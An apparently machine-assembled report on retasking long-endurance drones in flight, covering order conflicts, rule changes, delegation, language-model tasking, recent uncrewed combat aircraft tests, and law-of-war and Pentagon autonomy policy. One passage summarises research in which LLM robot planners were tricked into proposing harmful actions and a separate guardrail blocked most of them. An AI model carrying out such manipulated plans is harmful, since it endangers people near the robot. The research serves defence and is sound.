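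The review found much less work on "goal-level deliberation", in which a single aircraft decides whether to continue, drop or reorder its tasks. Most drones respond to failures with preset actions such as flying home. In the most complete design it covers, any change to the flight plan or objectives still needs the pilot in command. Another system weighs several criteria on board, but only to find a path to one destination.

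Nagarajan and colleagues propose software that generates several plans, scores each for mission success and the aircraft's survival, and carries out the best. If two plans achieve every goal, it would prefer the one with more landing sites in reach. They have not yet built the full system or tested it in flight. If they build it, the task check should come before the scoring, as it should when staff score tasks.

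### When two valid orders conflict

A rescue commander orders a drone to descend below 8,000 feet for a better picture. An air traffic controller orders it to stay above 10,000 feet until three o'clock, because firefighting aircraft are working underneath. Both have the authority to give these orders, but no altitude satisfies both. Flying at 9,000 feet would break both orders, and following whichever came last would leave the result to chance.

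The rescue commander probably specified an altitude only to get a clear picture. If so, the commander's order is a preference, while the controller's is a constraint, and the drone can stay at 11,000 feet and use a longer lens. Asking for the reason behind each order will settle many conflicts like this.

If both orders are constraints, the software should not choose between them. The drone should keep to its last accepted plan where that is still safe, alert both people who gave the orders, and refer the conflict to someone with authority over both of them. If the conflict is between two objectives, staff can compare the value of each as usual.

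### When a rule changes halfway through

A drone may already be breaking a new rule when the operator imposes it. Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel (2021), in *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs*, give the example of a drone patrolling the left side of an area while the right side is a no-fly zone. If the operator moves the patrol to the right and the no-fly zone to the left, the drone is inside the new no-fly zone and can leave only by entering the old one.

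Their software treats dropping the old rules and adopting the new ones as two separate events. It normally adopts the new rules before dropping the old, so at least one set always applies, but this is impossible in the swapped-zone case. If the operator allows a gap between the two sets, no rules constrain the drone during that gap. The solution is a third set of rules for the transition, which might, for example, allow the drone to cross only at the southern edge.

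Zudaire and colleagues tried this with a small Parrot quadcopter flying at 1.5 metres. A laptop on the ground took 7.4 seconds to work out the change while the drone continued its old patrol. The drone dropped the old rules inside the new no-fly zone and adopted the new ones when it left. It had to avoid two fixed obstacles throughout the transition.

In simulations, the software took 1.8 seconds to give a fixed-wing drone a smaller survey area, and 36.8 seconds to switch a quadcopter from a fire watch to a close search. A Reaper would fly more than two miles in 36.8 seconds. Zudaire and colleagues allow for such delays by preparing a response for every state the drone might be in when the new plan arrives. In one delivery example, a new rule forbids carrying three packages at once. A drone that has two packages and is on its way to collect another drops off the two before it changes missions.

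The method has so far handled one drone at a time, and the operator has to write the transition rules correctly. If people are working in both no-fly zones, for instance, neither group has its usual protection while the drone crosses. It is safer to clear one zone first, or to start the new ban late enough for the drone to leave.

### When every option breaks something

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from Singapore's driving handbooks, under which drivers should leave a metre when passing a parked vehicle and must not cross a double white line. If someone parks badly beside a double white line, a self-driving car may be unable to pass without breaking one of these rules. The car can stop and wait, but a drone with a failed engine has to come down somewhere.

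If every available plan breaks a limit, software that treats all limits as absolute would reject them all and give the drone no guidance. The people responsible therefore need to decide beforehand which limits should give way first. Air Combat Command's route planners already put preventing deaths ahead of preventing damage to property. The software could compare plans on the most important limit and use the next limit only to break a tie.

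Unlike penalty points, this ranking doesn't let enough small benefits outweigh a serious breach. But a drone that followed it literally would cross a hostile border to reduce the risk to people on the ground by one in a billion. Planners can prevent this by treating risks below some threshold as equal. They also have to decide where to rank border crossings, since a crossing might put lives at risk.

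The right ranking can change with the drone's location. In the wind-farm deliveries that Nagarajan and colleagues discuss, a drone in serious trouble may crash into the sea on purpose to protect workers and turbines. A drone carrying aid into a disaster area can't rely on this, because there may be no known safe place to crash. A crew that diverts a drone from one setting to the other must therefore update the drone's last resort as well as its route.

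### "Avoid people"

A drone can calculate its distance from a border, but it has to detect people before it can avoid them. The gatekeeper software checks paths against a "perceived safe set", which it builds from what the sensors have detected so far. If the sensors miss someone, the software can approve a path over that person, even though its proof is valid for the perceived safe set.

Even a good detector leaves a considerable risk of missing someone. If it finds each person 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of ten people in a field is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A second look may not help much, because someone hidden under a tree will probably still be hidden.

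Uncertainty about position is easier to handle. If the drone must stay 50 metres from a person and its distance estimate may be off by 20 metres, it can keep 70 metres away, though this works only for people it has detected. Naveed and colleagues describe four quadrotors that followed a person outdoors using margins of this kind.

Engineers can also express the rule as a probability, for example by requiring a 99 per cent chance of staying clear of people. *Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) simulates a surveillance mission in which a drone starts with poor estimates of its targets and chooses new controls as it observes them. Each choice took 2.9 seconds on average and up to 6.7 seconds. That may be fast enough for a drone watching a road from a distance, but not for one about to release a package.

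Another approach is to measure how often a warning system fails. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses simulated flights to set alarms for test pilots when nobody can calculate the exact limit. Roughly, if engineers set the alarm to catch 95 per cent of the dangerous cases in the simulations, it should catch about 95 per cent of real ones, provided that the real flights resemble the simulated ones. A new task can break that condition. For example, a person detector tested over farmland may do much worse over a flooded town, where people are on roofs or partly under water.

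For this reason, crews should where possible replace "avoid people" with limits they can check. They might keep the drone away from villages on the map, set a minimum height, and forbid a release until the camera has covered the whole area and a person has confirmed it is clear. The drone should treat ground it can't see as occupied, though it will then refuse some safe tasks, particularly over forest.

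Aid deliveries remain difficult even with these substitutes, because the package must not hit the people waiting for it. Someone on the ground could mark a landing area and keep it clear. Without such help, a drone that sees people at the drop point should wait, try another site, or take the package home.

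## How much of a task can be handed to the aircraft?

A monitor can keep a drone within its limits, but someone still has to choose what the drone does within those limits. A crew can direct every turn, or state a purpose and leave the rest to software. Leaving more to the software saves the crew work and lets the drone continue doing useful work after losing its link, but makes its behaviour harder to predict and test.

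### One request, five instructions

A ground unit asks a drone crew to watch a road junction until 4 p.m., when a convoy will pass. The crew could give the aircraft this task in at least five forms.

| Form of instruction | What the crew orders | What the machine must fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Control movement | "Bank left 15 degrees and tilt the camera down" | How far to move each control surface and camera motor |
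| Waypoint | "Fly to these four points at 15,000 feet and aim the camera at this coordinate" | All of that, plus the turns between points, engine power, corrections for wind and the camera angle |
| Named behaviour | "Orbit and watch this junction until four" | All of that, plus the size and direction of the orbit and how to stop buildings blocking the view |
| Goal | "Report any vehicle that stops at this junction before four" | All of that, plus which sensor to use, what counts as stopping, when to report and whether to leave briefly for a better view |
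| Statement of intent | "We want the convoy to get through safely at four" | All of that, plus what threatens the convoy, whether the junction is the right place to watch and when the job is done |

Suppose an aircraft is watching a junction on a convoy's route, and a bridge collapses two miles before the junction. If its orders are to orbit the junction, it will keep sending back pictures of an empty crossroads. If it has instead been told to protect the convoy and can choose how, it might find the collapsed bridge and warn the convoy. But it might also decide that a parked lorry a mile away is the greater threat, and leave the junction just as someone arrives to bury a bomb there.

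Most flights mix these forms. A Reaper crew works mainly with control movements and waypoints, but the stored landing profile is a named behaviour. *Beyond Pixie Dust* (Penney, Olsen and Deptula, 2022), a report for the Mitchell Institute, grades an aircraft separately on flying, mission work and teamwork with other aircraft. Each scale has five levels, of which the lower three are automation and the upper two autonomy. A drone that chooses its own path to the junction while a person decides which vehicle the camera follows could rate higher on flying than on mission work.

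At the upper two levels, according to an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, people task the aircraft by describing the effect they want. The aircraft may choose how and in what order to do the work, and may leave some tasks undone. If it does, it needs to report what it skipped, or a convoy's commander may wrongly assume that it watched a junction all afternoon.

### Calling a play

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, modelled delegation on American football. A team rehearses its plays, so the quarterback can call one in a few words and adjust it to suit the opponent. Miller and Parasuraman's Playbook software gives an operator a similar library of behaviours for uncrewed vehicles.

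Each play is a tree of smaller tasks. "Watch a place" might contain flying there, orbiting, aiming the camera, reporting and leaving, and some of these can be done in more than one way. The operator can call the play by name and accept the defaults, or fix any detail, such as the altitude or the direction of approach. Planning software fills in the rest and checks whether the vehicle can carry out the plan. The operator decides how much to delegate each time, so a crew can set the altitude on one flight and leave it to the software on the next.

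Defaults need checking after a diversion, just as lost-link routes do. A default orbit at 12,000 feet that is sensible over a plain may be dangerous in a valley with helicopters. The software can offer an alternative when a task isn't feasible, show the crew the planned actions in order before the aircraft starts, and warn them during the task if success has become unlikely.

The main experiments on the idea used RoboFlag, a computer version of capture the flag. In *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Robots* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005), people supervised up to eight simulated robots against an opposing team of the same size. The players could call automated plays, steer individual robots by waypoint, or do both.

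In one experiment, the delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened the missions when players couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In another, players did best when they could use both plays and waypoints, although they reported a slightly higher workload. A third compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract an order could be and whether it could go to several robots at once. Flexible interfaces helped players who had four robots but not those who had eight.

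The players were directing simple robots in a short game, so the numbers don't apply to Reapers. The result with eight robots is still a warning for anyone who wants one operator to direct a large group, because with enough vehicles, choosing how much to delegate may take as much time as it saves. The benefit of mixing plays with waypoints probably does apply to Reapers, because no library of plays covers every situation and a crew needs some way to direct the aircraft when none fits.

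The U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners later built IMPACT, a larger system based on the same principle. One operator directed a dozen simulated air, ground and sea vehicles defending a military base, and could call plays by mouse, touch or voice. Software recommended which vehicles to use.

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested how well people could judge such recommendations. For each mission, a software agent offered a first-choice plan and a second choice. The first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight, because the agent didn't account for outside information such as fresh intelligence or the commander's intent. People judged the plans more accurately when the agent showed more of its reasoning and its uncertainty, and they took no longer to decide.

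This is more encouraging than the evidence from Uruzgan, where a plausible explanation helped to mislead the crew. But the participants could find the agent's mistake because they had information it lacked. An operator who knows only what the software displays cannot check it this way.

### Postponing, questioning or refusing a goal

A play ends when the aircraft finishes it or the crew calls another. In goal reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence research, the software can also reconsider its goals. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) describes an agent, ARTUE, that does this in four steps. It detects a difference between what it expected and what it observes, looks for an explanation, forms a new goal in response, and decides which of its goals to pursue now. The agent performed well in simulated naval missions that included events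 it had no plan for.

At the junction, the drone might count no vehicles when the expected rate is 40 an hour. A closed bridge, a public holiday or a warning to local people about a bomb could each explain this, and each calls for a different response. The drone might fly up the road to look at the bridge, keep watching, or alert the convoy. Most of the risk lies in choosing the explanation, because a drone that chooses wrongly will set a goal that makes sense only for a situation that doesn't exist. The people watching the white Corolla in Kabul made the same error.

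The software may also need to turn down a goal that a person has given it. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"*, propose that a robot test an instruction with five questions:

- Does it know how to do this?
- Is it physically able to?
- Can it do this now, given its other goals?
- Does the speaker's role oblige it to comply?
- Would doing it break a rule?

In their demonstration, a small humanoid robot on a table refuses to walk forward because it would fall off the edge. The person promises to catch it, and the robot walks.

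A refusal is much more useful when it comes with a reason, because the person can then change the circumstances, the task or the timing. If a drone replies "two and a half hours available, not five", staff can shorten the task or reschedule it. The robot's trust in the promise is harder to copy, because someone who tells a drone that the helicopters have left the valley may be entitled to lift the restriction and still be wrong.

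Postponing a goal can have the same result as refusing it. A drone that puts off watching the junction until half past four, for example, will miss the convoy. The software should therefore notify the crew when it postpones a goal and give the new expected time.

### What an officer brings to an order

Armies already rely on people to act on intent. A lieutenant who is ordered to "get the convoy through safely" has trained with others who use those words in the same way, and has seen what happened to officers who read earlier orders too literally. The lieutenant also knows things that nobody would write down, such as that flying low over a roadside funeral may give the camera a better view but turn the district against the convoy. If the order makes no sense, the lieutenant can ask about it, and will have to answer for the result whether or not they ask.

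People are worse at acting on a commander's intent than doctrine implies. Shattuck (2000) reports in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* an experiment in which company commanders received an order from their own battalion commander and then faced developments the order did not cover. Their decisions matched what the battalion commander wanted only 34 per cent of the time, even though these officers shared a profession, a unit and a language. The investigator and the Predator pilot in the Uruzgan case likewise gave the word "conservative" opposite meanings.

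The result means that software doesn't have to be perfect to match a human subordinate, but it also shows how little of a commander's purpose fits into a short written statement. A modern language model has probably absorbed much of the published doctrine, so vocabulary is no longer the main gap. It is more likely to lack recent local knowledge, such as what this commander was worried about that morning or which village elder is helping the battalion.

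Commanders could narrow the gap by adding to each statement of intent what would count as success, what they would give up to get it, and what should make the aircraft stop and ask. They could also test the software as Shattuck tested officers, by having staff give it old orders, introduce surprises, and compare its choices with those of the commanders who wrote the orders. The software should then have more freedom only in the kinds of situation where its choices usually match the commanders'.

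### Orders in plain language

A language model can turn a typed or spoken request into calls to the drone's existing functions, such as "fly to", "orbit" and "take picture". The model usually receives the request, a description of each function, some rules and perhaps a map. It writes a short program or a list of steps, which ordinary flight software carries out. Vemprala and colleagues (2023) tried this with a real drone in *ChatGPT for Robotics*. The model wrote code for a zigzag flight to inspect shelves, and responded to ambiguous instructions with questions for the user.

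For larger areas, the model also has to find places on a map. In *UAV-VLA* (2025), Sautenkov and colleagues gave their system satellite images and requests such as to fly round all the buildings and return. One model extracted the goals from the text, another found the objects in the image, and the first then wrote the flight plan. Across 30 images, the routes were 22 per cent longer than those a person drew, and the system misplaced objects by an average of 34 metres. That is accurate enough to photograph a warehouse from a height, but it could put the camera on the wrong house in a village street.

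Another 2025 paper, *GSCE*, describes a prompt that combines guidelines, descriptions of the drone's skills, explicit constraints and worked examples. Drone code generated with this prompt succeeded more often than code generated with simpler prompts. But the constraints are only text, so the model can still generate code that violates them.

Researchers have therefore put a separate checker between the model and the robot. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes one called RoboGuard. In it, a model that is kept from receiving the user's order turns general safety rules into precise ones for the robot's current surroundings. A second program then uses temporal logic, as shields do, to alter any plan that breaks those rules. When the researchers tricked the planning model into proposing harmful actions, the robot carried out 92 per cent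 of the unsafe plans without RoboGuard and fewer than 2.5 per cent with it. Safe plans worked as well as before. *SafePlan* (Obi and colleagues, 2025) screens the request as well as the plan, and accepted 90.5 per cent fewer harmful requests than other methods.

Neither result comes from a long-endurance drone, and attackers may find new tricks. RoboGuard's rules also come from a language model, so a badly worded rule could let a bad plan through. Fuel and airspace limits don't need a language model, because engineers can write them directly.

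A rule checker can't detect that the drone is about to watch the wrong junction, since both junctions may be legal and within reach, so the system has to ask a person. In *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023), Ren and colleagues have a language model list several possible actions and score each one. They use past examples to set a threshold, and the robot acts alone only if a single option passes it. If two or more pass, the robot asks a person to choose. The method can guarantee a chosen success rate if new tasks resemble the examples and the person answers correctly.

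Clarifying questions take up the operator's time, but if a question takes 20 seconds and flying to the wrong junction wastes 30 minutes, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a misunderstanding is above 1.1 per cent. An operator who sees "Confirm route?" for the fiftieth time will probably press yes out of habit. A question such as "The junction by the mosque, or the one by the fuel station?" is better because the operator has to read it and choose.

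Many of these experiments used models much weaker than those available in late 2026, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. But they will still have to ask when an order doesn't specify which of two junctions is meant.

Lockheed Martin has tried a related arrangement on a Stalker XE, a light drone that can fly for more than eight hours. According to iHLS's *No Need to Panic*, which relays another outlet's account, the aircraft developed a fuel problem and the software prepared several responses, including sending the drone home and handing its mission to a second drone. The operator chose the handover through a chat-style screen, and it went ahead without further help. The account doesn't make clear whether a language model or an ordinary planner produced the options. Either way, the operator chose between objectives and the software worked out the details.

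### What newer aircraft have done

In tests, the U.S. Air Force is delegating more tasks to collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with piloted fighters. The tests show which tasks the service is prepared to hand over, although these jets are not long-endurance drones.

Much of the early work used the MQ-20 Avenger, a General Atomics jet that has stood in for these aircraft for more than five years. On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to direct one over Nevada. General Atomics paid for the flight, and its spokesman called the mission "hypothetical", according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*.

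The Air Force took part in a later trial at Edwards Air Force Base. According to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026), which cites a statement from General Atomics, the fighter pilot told the MQ-20 to manoeuvre, change waypoints, fly a combat air patrol and carry out simulated attacks. These commands are mostly waypoints and named behaviours. The company's president also said the software used the aircraft's sensors to make "independent decisions". The company did not disclose which ones, so the phrase could mean choosing when to turn during a patrol or choosing which aircraft to attack.

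Two purpose-built designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42 and Anduril's YFQ-44, have since taken over much of the testing. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (February 2026) announced that both had begun semi-autonomous flight tests, with mission software from RTX Collins on the YFQ-42 and from Shield AI on the YFQ-44. The government owns the standard that connects software to aircraft, so it can change one without replacing the other. This makes better software easier to install, but each new combination needs its own tests because a behaviour that works on one airframe may exceed another's limits.

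Several functions followed during the year:

- In July, the U.S. Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired a missile at a digital target, with a human overseeing the release.
- In October, an F-22 took tactical control of a YFQ-44A in flight, as reported by Singsit (2026), in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.
- In November, Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported that Shield AI's software had flown several of the aircraft together and through tactics for fighting opponents too far away to see.
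- In December, a YFQ-42 launched a missile from its internal bay, according to Singsit (2026), in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*.

The July test came after flights with an inert missile and checks of the data link. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, officials say those checks were meant to ensure that the aircraft executed operator commands precisely. That tests whether the aircraft follows a specific order. It provides no evidence that the aircraft could have picked the right target, since the target existed only as data.

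Ordinary airmen have also used the aircraft. In an exercise at Edwards, an experimental unit flew every YFQ-44A sortie without relying on engineers or test pilots to control the aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. This matters because engineers know which orders their software handles badly and may avoid them without noticing.

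Together, these tests show that the aircraft can take orders from a fighter in flight, keep formation, follow set tactics and release a weapon when a person approves. Each test was a single event, so a buyer would also need to know how many attempts failed and how often a person stepped in. The tests do not show whether the aircraft can sensibly decide what to do next when its task no longer fits the situation.

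### A cheaper successor to the Reaper

Losses over Iran have made this question urgent for long-endurance drones. The United States had lost 45 Reapers in the war by 13 August 2026, around a quarter of the fleet, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026), which cites the Washington Post. Air & Space Forces Magazine's entry for the year lists only about a dozen, presumably because it dates from earlier in the war. At $30 million to $50 million each, 45 Reapers cost between $1.35 billion and $2.25 billion.

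In July, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies to propose a cheaper drone called the Massed Modular Aircraft. Breaking Defense's *DIU seeks cheaper drones to carry out Reaper missions* (2026) reported that the office did not present it as a direct replacement for the MQ-9 Reaper. But the Air Force said in *Air Force shapes requirements for a new era of uncrewed airpower* that the work would inform the requirements for "the MQ-9's successor".

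The Air Force plans to buy at least 180 of the drones, at about $10 million each before sensors and weapons. It accepts that they will be easier to shoot down than a more expensive design. On 7 December, DefenseScoop's *Air Force, DIU usher MMA competition along with 7 new awards* (2026) reported that seven companies, including General Atomics, Anduril and Shield AI, would develop prototypes. Design reviews are due in early 2027 and test flights in late 2028, so the aircraft's abilities are still requirements or promises.

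The requirements in the Defense Innovation Unit's *Massed Modular Aircraft* make dynamic tasking almost unavoidable. The drone must carry its load to a target at least 2,300 nautical miles away and return without refuelling, at a speed of at least 200 knots. Flying the minimum distance at the minimum speed takes 11 and a half hours, so any order the crew gives at take-off will be that old when the aircraft arrives.

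The office wants one operator to control several aircraft. It also wants each aircraft to taxi, take off, land and divert to another airfield when its main links are badly degraded or gone. It lists both as secondary attributes, which companies may trade off against other attributes. Taxiing and landing are narrow behaviours that engineers can define and test. Diverting may also require the aircraft to choose an airfield, but planners can approve a list beforehand, as they do for the Global Hawk.

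The primary attributes include software that engineers can verify with formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification. This also favours narrow behaviours, because an engineer can specify "never descend below this height before reaching the runway" but would struggle to specify "help the convoy".

### Broad tasks or narrow ones

Crew numbers are one reason to delegate broadly. Penney and her co-authors estimate that keeping one remotely piloted aircraft on station around the clock takes about 200 people, so twenty such patrols would need 4,000. Better software won't come close to replacing all of them, because many presumably repair aircraft or study images. It could still reduce the number of people flying each aircraft, at least until one operator has more proposals to check than time allows.

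Broken links are the better reason to hand more of a task to the aircraft. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, the same team write that a remotely piloted aircraft without its link will "go stupid" and fall back on its lost-link procedure. If an opponent jams the link all day, an aircraft that can only wait for instructions may be useless.

Broad delegation is much harder to test. If the "watch a place" play has four settings with five values each, there are 625 versions, and a simulator can run them all in a range of winds. If the software can build its own six-step plan from ten plays, there are a million possible sequences, not counting variations in settings. A task check can catch plans that break fuel or airspace limits, but engineers have no comparable check for whether a plan is a sensible way to help the convoy. Penney and her co-authors, who favour more autonomy, accept that the behaviour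 of such a system is "logical, but not always predictable".

Software can do very well at an open-ended task if the goal is clear. In simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a program beat a human pilot in all five engagements without being told which way to turn. But developers can score a simulated dogfight and run millions of them. Nobody can score "get the convoy through safely" until the convoy has arrived, and even then the drone may have had nothing to do with an uneventful journey.

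Losing a $10 million drone to a poor decision costs less than losing a Reaper, so commanders can let it run a greater risk of being lost. But a cheap drone endangers the people below as much as an expensive one does.

For most long-endurance flights, the evidence favours tested plays with adjustable settings, plus waypoints for cases that no play covers. Software, including a language model, can suggest which plays to use and in what order, provided a separate program checks the limits and a person approves any change of objective. Giving the aircraft a goal is reasonable where a mistake would waste only time, such as searching an empty stretch of sea. A person needs to decide each use of a weapon, for both legal and practical reasons.

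The crew can approve alternatives before jamming cuts the link, so that the drone doesn't have to sit idle or act on intent. At the junction, the crew might allow the drone to search two miles of road in either direction if traffic stops, store the pictures, and transmit a warning on the convoy's radio frequency if it finds a blocked bridge. The crew might also forbid it to follow any vehicle away from the road. If the link fails at two o'clock, the drone can still find the collapsed bridge before the convoy sets out.

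## What do law and policy require when a task changes in flight?

When a commander redirects an armed drone, the same laws of war apply to new facts, so someone usually has to judge again whether an attack would be legal. Governments add their own policies on weapons that can choose targets. The main legal limits on an unarmed surveillance flight concern airspace.

### Duties before and during an attack

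Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Britain has ratified it. The United States has not, but it accepts the treaty's basic duties as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

The duty of distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. They may target civilians only while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting, and they may not target fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. The duty of proportionality forbids any attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target and choosing a weapon and a time that put fewer civilians at risk.

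Article 57 of the protocol also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack they have already decided on if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The duty to verify a target falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the duty to cancel is not limited to them. Lawyers generally think it also applies to the people carrying out the attack. On that reading, a sensor operator who sees children enter a compound can't leave the problem to the commander who approved the strike.

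"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a crew with six hours of fuel and no friendly troops in danger must check more than one supporting soldiers under fire. The duty to cancel also depends on what people notice, so a crew that misses a child has not necessarily broken the law. The Uruzgan inquiry made many criticisms but found no breach.

### Why an earlier judgement may not carry over

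Under the protocol, an object is a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A bridge may qualify at noon, when enemy tanks are about to cross it, but not at six, after the tanks have surrendered.

In the invented Reaper flight, the crew had approval to attack a mortar team in a walled compound. Different changes would undo different parts of that approval.

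| What changes | What may still hold | What someone must judge again |
|---|---|---|
| The team drives to a market, in view all the way | Who the men are | Harm to civilians, and the choice of weapon |
| The convoy leaves the valley | Who the men are | The advantage of attacking, since they no longer threaten the convoy |
| The crew loses the truck and finds a similar one | The description of the truck | Whether it is the same truck, and then everything else |
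| The men put up their hands | The mortar's status as a target | Whether anyone can destroy it without harming them |
| Staff send the crew to a second mortar | The rules of engagement | Everything about the new target |

An approval can also go out of date while the target stays still. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any ten minutes that a civilian will walk into an empty compound. The chance that someone has arrived is about 10 per cent after 20 minutes and 46 per cent after two hours. A crew that is still watching can look again before it fires. If an aircraft attacks after losing its link, nobody can look again, so whoever approves the attack has to allow beforehand for what might change.

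### Which weapons the American directive covers

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets American policy on weapons that can choose targets. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest published edition.

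The directive covers less of today's drone flying than its title suggests. It excludes unarmed aircraft, such as the Global Hawk. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, including laser-guided ones, so it largely doesn't cover an ordinary Hellfire strike from a Reaper. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive also doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. The directive will matter more as aircraft gain software that can find and attack targets.

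Under U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. The definition still applies if an operator is watching and can stop the attack. A semi-autonomous system may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, but its software may still find, track and rank potential targets and time the shot.

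A specific target group has to be a particular set of things, such as one formation of tanks, rather than a type, such as a model of tank. The wording of a new order can therefore determine which definition applies.

| New order to an armed aircraft | Has the operator selected the target? |
|---|---|
| "Attack this truck", with the truck marked on the video | Yes, an individual target |
| "Attack the three trucks now leaving the depot" | Yes, a specific group |
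| "Attack any truck of this model on the road" | No, only a type |
| "Stop the mortar fire on the convoy" | No, only a result |

If software carries out either of the last two orders without a person choosing the target, the aircraft is acting as an autonomous weapon, even though it might have been semi-autonomous an hour earlier. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published after the president's order, describes hardware that could fit either category. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision.

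### The tanks that scatter

Just Security also describes a case that the definitions don't settle. Reconnaissance aircraft find a formation of tanks, and a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it 20 minutes later. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to hide. The operator selected a particular formation, but it is unclear whether the drones may now search for its tanks one by one.

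If a surveillance drone has followed each tank continuously since the operator selected it, the selection plausibly still holds, because these are the same tanks. If not, the swarm has to look for vehicles that resemble them. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the search area could cover 314 square kilometres and include tanks that nobody selected. Choosing among them by appearance is choosing by type, which does not count as an operator's selection under the directive.

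Even continuous tracking preserves only the selection. A tank that has parked beside a school needs a new judgement about civilian harm.

The problem grows with distance. If a Massed Modular Aircraft took 11.5 hours to reach its target, an operator would have to renew any selection made at take-off.

### Human judgement, time and place

Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats in 2016 described the phrase as deliberately vague because the right level depends on where and how a military uses the weapon. The phrase doesn't require an operator to control the weapon constantly.

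The diplomats' reasoning implies that someone should reconsider the level of human control after a diversion. Approving an area and a kind of target in advance might be enough for attacking warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea. If the commander then sends the aircraft to a busy port, a person may need to approve each target.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The department sets no figures for these limits.

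Suppose a commander allows an attack on a missile launcher inside a five-kilometre square until four o'clock, then diverts the aircraft to the next valley at half past three. The permission doesn't move with the aircraft, so the crew needs a new area and time, and should delete the old ones. Otherwise the aircraft could act on them later, as the Reaper in 2017 flew an emergency mission left over from its previous crew.

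### When the link fails before an attack

If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft lost communications, the previous edition of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) prohibited it from selecting and engaging targets that an operator had not already selected.

The 2023 edition has no separate rule like this, and mentions degraded communications only in a list of possible causes of failure. The definition of semi-autonomous weapons has much the same effect, because an operator must have selected the target whether or not the link works. An approved autonomous weapon may continue without a link if it stays within its limits. If it can't stay within them, it must break off, because it can't request operator input without a link.

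Neither edition deals fully with a link that fails just after the operator selects a target. The selection is valid, but if a bus then stops beside the target, nobody can call off the attack. Giving each selection a short expiry time would reduce this risk. Five minutes might suit a moving truck, while the limit for a bunker on an uninhabited island could be much longer.

### Approving the weapon and approving the attack

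Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military starts using them. This approval covers the type of weapon and can stay valid for years. Permission to attack a particular target is separate, and a commander may give it minutes before the attack.

A diversion can take an aircraft outside both. The Department of Defense requires a new senior review for a modified weapon if its intended missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from those already approved. A new order by radio doesn't modify an aircraft in the ordinary sense, so this rule may not apply. But commanders must use each weapon in a way that fits its design, testing, training and approval. If officials approved a drone for attacking radars in open desert, a commander can't simply send it to find snipers in a city.

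Some defensive weapons don't need the senior review. For example, a Reaper could carry an operator-supervised system that automatically shoots down missiles aimed at it. If a commander ordered the same system to find and attack the missile launchers, the exemption probably wouldn't apply, because the system would no longer be defending the aircraft in the ordinary sense. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

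Congress may turn parts of this policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June. The bill would require ways to intervene in or end an attack, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. After a diversion, such records could show investigators which order the software was following. The House committee's version leaves more decisions to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain.

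### The British approach

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the British Ministry of Defence did not rule out artificial intelligence in weapons, but required "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. A person could provide this by supervising in real time or by setting the weapon's limits beforehand.

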